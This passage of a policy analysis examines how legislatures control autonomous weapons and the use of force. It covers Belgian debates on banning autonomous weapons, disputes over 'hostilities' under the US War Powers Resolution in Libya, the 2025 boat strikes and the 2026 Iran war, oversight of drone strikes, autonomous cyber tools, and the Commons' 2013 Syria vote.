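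The case against comes partly from supporters of limits. The Belgian Red Cross told the committee in 2021 that autonomous weapons are not a specific category of weapon, because autonomy in selecting and attacking targets could be added to any existing system. It named air defences, systems that protect vehicles, and loitering munitions. The Red Cross still wanted binding limits, so it did not think this difficulty made a law impossible. But the difficulty does make a law harder to enforce, because governments proved they had given up mines by blowing up their stocks, and they have no comparable way to prove they have given up a software setting. Naessens (2025), a military member of Belgium's negotiating team, asked how anyone can regulate something without an agreed definition.

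Victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to identify, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Campaigners are well organised and testified in Belgium, as they had on landmines, but they have far fewer documented cases to show legislators.

Military value is the largest obstacle to restricting autonomous weapons in the same way. Armies had used mines for decades, and many officers considered antipersonnel mines dispensable. Autonomous drones, however, are becoming more useful as jamming spreads. Even with a clear definition of the weapon and an active campaign against it, Congress retreated when the Pentagon insisted that it needed mines in Korea. The parliaments of Finland and its neighbours likewise left the mine ban treaty, despite its clear definition and the well-known victims of mines, when their countries decided they needed mines against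 Russia.

A broad ban on autonomous weapons therefore looks unlikely to pass or to last in countries that expect a war. A narrow ban, on weapons that find and attack people without an operator choosing the targets, has better prospects where armed forces do not yet depend on such weapons. Belgium was in that position in 2018, when the Chamber could probably have put a prohibition into law without giving up much. Seven years later, members had to consider a domestic manufacturer and the war in Ukraine.

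## Votes on war when no soldiers are at risk

A legislature that cannot agree on how much autonomy to allow a weapon can still refuse to authorize the war in which armed forces would use it. This may be the more important power, because an autonomous weapon that is never used kills nobody. In the United States, however, the main law on the subject, the War Powers Resolution, depends on the word "hostilities," and unmanned weapons have made it easier to dispute what that word covers.

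### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto as the Vietnam War was ending. It requires a president who sends American forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours. The president then has 60 days to end the operation, unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

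The 60-day clock starts when the report is due, even if the president never sends one. Presidents have still tried to avoid starting it. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, of which only one cited the clause that triggers the deadline. That report concerned the 1975 rescue of an American merchant ship, the Mayaguez, and the fighting was already over when it was sent. Leaving out the clause should make no legal difference, but no court has ordered a president to withdraw forces because the 60 days had passed.

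The law also lets Congress order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, most lawyers have thought this provision unconstitutional. Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. A president can therefore continue a war with the support of little more than a third of one chamber.

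The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that drafted it chose the word over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired. Two years later, government lawyers gave Congress a narrower reading, in which American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Under that reading, attacks on an enemy that cannot shoot back may not count as hostilities.

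### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 American forces joined an air campaign to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. President Obama reported it to Congress on time. The United States handed command to NATO in early April, but American forces continued to attack air defences and, later that month, began firing at selected targets from Predator drones. Congress had not authorised the operation when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May.

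In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the deadline did not apply to Libya for four reasons: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest. He argued that the Congress of 1973 had mainly worried about the safety of American forces and about wars that would be hard to leave. He added that the conclusion might have been different if any of the four conditions had been missing.

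Koh was therefore not claiming that drone strikes never count as hostilities. But drones made his case easier to make, because they have no pilot on board for the enemy to kill or capture. That also removes the risk that an attempt to rescue a captured pilot could widen a small war.

In *Libya and War Powers*, a statement at the same hearing, the constitutional scholar Fisher (2011) objected that this reasoning would let a powerful country "pulverize" another from the air without engaging in hostilities, as long as few of its own people died. He noted that Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, which had helped persuade Congress to pass the law, involved no ground troops and few American casualties. He also quoted Senator Richard Durbin's remark that "hostilities by remote control are still hostilities". At the time, the Pentagon was paying aircrews over Libya an extra $225 a month for imminent danger.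 Koh answered that troops in Greece and Indonesia received similar pay.

The administration's lawyers were divided. According to JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution*, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought the operation amounted to hostilities. Koh acknowledged in *Questions for the Record* (2011) that American forces were in an "armed conflict" under international law. That is hard to reconcile with his testimony if "hostilities" is a broader term than "armed conflict", though he could fairly reply that Congress had knowingly left "hostilities" vague.

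Congress did not settle the matter. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against cutting off most of its funding. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text declaring that precision strikes by unmanned aircraft were hostilities, but the full Senate never voted on it. The campaign continued until October.

### Suspected drug boats in 2025

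On 2 September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs. By 2 November they had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. Trump had reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional authorization ran out on 3 November.

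Shortly before it, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told a few members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities and could continue without congressional approval, as Lyngaas reported in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, a senior official explained that the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", whereas most of these strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships that the boats' crews could not reach.

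The official's explanation goes further than Koh's, because it relied almost entirely on the safety of American forces, while Koh relied on four conditions together. Just Security replied that presidents of both parties had reported low-risk attacks as hostilities, including Clinton's cruise missile strikes in 1998 and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. That evidence is somewhat unclear, because presidents usually avoided citing the clause on hostilities. Just Security's stronger objection is that the administration said the country was in an armed conflict with the smugglers while denying that there were any hostilities.

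If the administration's reading stands, a president can keep attacking people who cannot shoot back as long as funding lasts. Better autonomous drones could extend that freedom to wars against stronger enemies, because they could enter defended airspace without a crew and operate despite jamming.

Outsiders still cannot read the full legal argument. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported at the end of September that the administration was withholding it on national security grounds. In October 2025, before the 60 days were up, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes.

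Members' views of the law have tended to depend on who was president. In 2011 the Democratic leaders Nancy Pelosi and Harry Reid accepted Obama's position, while Republican senators including John Cornyn and Rand Paul insisted that the deadline applied. In 2025 most Democrats wanted to enforce the law and most Republicans did not. Paul was one of the few who took the same position both times.

### Do unmanned weapons make war more popular?

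Critics of drones have long feared that voters will accept wars more readily if none of their own soldiers can die. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this in survey experiments. They described military operations to Americans and varied the kind of force used. Respondents were more willing to support drone strikes than ground troops, although the effect varied by situation.

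That comparison probably overstates what drones change. A president without drones might use cruise missiles or high-flying bombers instead of sending an army, and those also put few Americans in danger. The experiments also asked people for their opinion of an operation described to them, while a government using drones may never have to ask the public. The bigger problem for a legislature may be that nobody demands a vote on the operation.

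Unmanned weapons can also make a crisis less dangerous. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of an aircraft with a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory attack because killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may therefore make governments less likely to escalate but more willing to use force on a small scale, which is the kind of force legislatures are worst at controlling.

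### Watching the strike videos

Congress had less need to argue about the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit in the covert drone campaign against al-Qaeda, because the executive relied on the authorisation for the use of force that Congress had passed in September 2001. The intelligence committees oversaw individual strikes after they happened. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said in February 2013 that it received details of each strike shortly afterwards. She said its staff had held 35 monthly meetings with officials to examine strike records, including video, and to ask about legality, accuracy and civilian deaths.

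This was police-patrol oversight, and much more detailed than any oversight of autonomous weapons that Congress is publicly known to have done. Its effect is harder to establish. A senior aide told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that the staff had never seen anything they thought inappropriate. The CIA may have been careful, perhaps because it knew others would watch the videos, or the staff may have come to see the strikes as the agency did. There is no public record of a review that stopped a type of strike.

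A video records an explosion and the people nearby, but not whether the intelligence about them was correct. Feinstein said that civilian deaths had typically been in single figures each year. In 2016 the government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians, an average of roughly 9 to 17 a year, and independent groups counted many more. If software had picked the targets, the staff would also have needed its records to learn why it had picked them.

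The committees did use their power in other ways. In early 2013 senators would not confirm John Brennan as head of the CIA until they obtained secret legal opinions on killing American citizens. A year later, according to the Washington Post, Congress used a secret part of a spending law to obstruct Obama's plan to move the drone campaign from the CIA to the Pentagon. But in 2014 senators dropped a proposal to publish yearly casualty figures after the director of national intelligence objected.

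*Parliamentary Oversight of International Operations*, by Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, quotes a definition of meaningful oversight that requires the ability to oversee, the willingness to gather information and the power to use it to affect the military or the executive. The intelligence committees had all three, but they seem to have used their power, which came from their influence on the budget, more to protect the programme than to limit it.

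### Conflicts that software could start

The videos showed attacks that a person had ordered. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) argues that autonomous cyber tools could, on their own, draw a state into serious tension or even armed conflict without advance notice. Legislatures already struggle to follow cyber operations because such operations, unlike troop deployments, are hard to see and need little public support.

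A defensive program that detects an attack on a military network could, within seconds, disable the foreign servers the attack seems to come from. Those servers might also run part of another country's electricity grid. US law requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. By the time members read the notice, the other government may have retaliated, and members would be voting on a conflict that no elected politician had chosen to start.

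*Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* also describes a loss of control inside the executive. Before an ordinary military operation, diplomats and government lawyers can object. A tool that acts immediately leaves them no time to do so, and influence moves to the defence officials who prepared it. Deeks wants legislatures to secure a role for themselves before such tools are widely used, and wants executives to keep involving officials from the foreign, intelligence and justice ministries.

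To control an autonomous cyber weapon, a legislature would have to make the important decision before the weapon is switched on. A committee could ask which countries' networks the weapon may enter, what damage it may do and when it must wait for a person's approval. Members could approve these limits in a closed session to keep them secret from an enemy.

The example also shows why votes on war cannot entirely replace rules on autonomy. If a machine can take the first hostile step, a legislature that wants to control the start of a war also has to consider what the machine is allowed to do.

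### Iran in 2026

The war with Iran suggests that danger to soldiers is not enough to make the War Powers Resolution work. Senator Tim Kaine told his colleagues that dozens of American troops had died and hundreds had been injured. The president had not asked Congress for authorisation and, by Kaine's account, continued the war past the resolution's 60-day limit.

Members of Congress tried several times to stop the war with Iran. In June the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed, the first against the war to pass both chambers. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) calls the resolution symbolic in its headline, which suggests that CBS expected it to have little or no legal force. Kaine later said that Trump had not complied.

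In July, Senate Democrats blocked the yearly defence bill, partly to protest against the war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed another concurrent resolution on 15 September. On 24 September a resolution in the Senate failed by 49 votes to 50, with four Republicans in favour (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026). The vote of one absent Democrat might have produced a tie, but DeCamp noted in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance could then have voted against the resolution, as he had on one about Venezuela.

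On 19 November, the Senate rejected the House's September resolution by 48 to 51. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) lists only three Republicans in favour, so Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had supported the September measure, must have voted against this one. The Defense Post reports that the compromise defence bill published in December sets no limits on the war.

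A week before the bill appeared, a retired Coast Guard admiral urged Congress to use it to end the boat strikes (Bert 2026, *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*). Whether the final text restricts them is unconfirmed. A condition in such a large bill would be hard to veto, as the antisatellite test ban was.

During the war, US forces also began using AI on a large scale to plan strikes. In March the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported that they were using Anthropic's Claude, within a targeting system supplied by Palantir, even though Trump had just ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. According to the Post, the system suggested targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, confirmed that his forces used AI to sort through data and said people made the final decisions about what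 to attack.

The resolution that failed in November would have withdrawn American forces, with an exception for defence against an imminent attack. It did not address how long an officer should spend on a target that software had suggested, so a senator who supported the war but disliked the use of AI in targeting could not express that view by voting on the resolution.

### The attack that the Commons stopped

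British members of parliament were more successful in August 2013. After a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government, and David Cameron wanted Britain to take part. He recalled the Commons from its summer break, and on 29 August it rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. Thirty of Cameron's Conservatives and nine of his Liberal Democrat partners voted against it. Cameron said at once that he would respect the result, although no law required him to.

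| | Libya, 2011 | Drug boats, 2025 | Iran, 2026 | Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | US Congress | US Congress | US Congress | House of Commons |
| Danger to its own forces | Low | Almost none | Dozens killed | Probably low |
| Vote before the attack | No | No | No | Yes |
| Main result | House refused to approve or defund | Senate rejected a halt, 48–51 | Both chambers passed a resolution, and later ones failed | Motion defeated, 285–272 |
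| What the executive did | Continued | Continued | Continued | Called off British action |

Timing seems to explain more of the difference than the risk to soldiers does. The attack on Syria would probably have relied on cruise missiles, with little risk to British forces. But Cameron needed a majority before he could begin the attack, while the American presidents had already begun military action and only had to defeat attempts to stop it. Members who vote against a war in progress also face the charge of abandoning the troops.

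The public was also paying close attention. Polls at the time found that about half of Britons opposed missile strikes and about a quarter supported them. Many people remembered that the government had taken the country into Iraq in 2003 on faulty intelligence. Members could expect voters to remember how they voted on the strikes, unlike how they voted on rules for autonomous weapons.

The government also published a summary of its legal advice and a letter from its intelligence committee, which judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Many members thought this was not enough and wanted to wait for United Nations inspectors. They could refuse without seeing secret information because the government had to persuade them.

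But the Commons' control proved fragile. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had not yet approved military action. Cameron told members more than two weeks later and justified the strike as self-defence. In April 2018 Theresa May joined American and French missile strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first. Both operations were small and quick and carried little risk to British forces. The German Bundestag's right to approve missions is firmer because it rests on constitutional law.

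### Whether control over wars matters more

Legislative control over whether to go to war has larger consequences, when it works, than control over the autonomy of weapons. The Commons vote prevented all British strikes on Syria in August 2013, whereas a rule on autonomy would only have changed how Britain carried them out. The decision is also easier for legislators to understand, because they can judge whether to bomb a country without knowing how a drone classifies a vehicle. Voters can then judge them on how they voted.

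The American record shows that a legislature's power to vote on war is a poor reason to neglect the weapons themselves. Congress did not stop the operation in Libya, the boat strikes or the war with Iran. It did end the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off money from 15 August 1973, but Nixon was politically weak and large majorities were tired of the war. A Congress that usually cannot stop a war may still be able to influence the weapons used in it through the yearly defence bill.

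Approving a war does not settle how much autonomy military systems may have, and legislators are unlikely to withdraw troops later over a software setting. If they want a say on autonomy, they need to decide it separately, preferably in peacetime.

Some reforms would help with both problems. The National Security Powers Act, a bill that senators of both parties introduced in 2021, would have defined hostilities to include lethal force used remotely, shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days and cut off funding automatically when the time ran out. Under that definition, the limit would have applied to the boat strikes even though no American was in danger, and it should also apply to a drone that selects its own targets. Congress has not passed the bill. The automatic cut-off matters most because a president would have to win a vote to continue a war, as Cameron had to before starting one.
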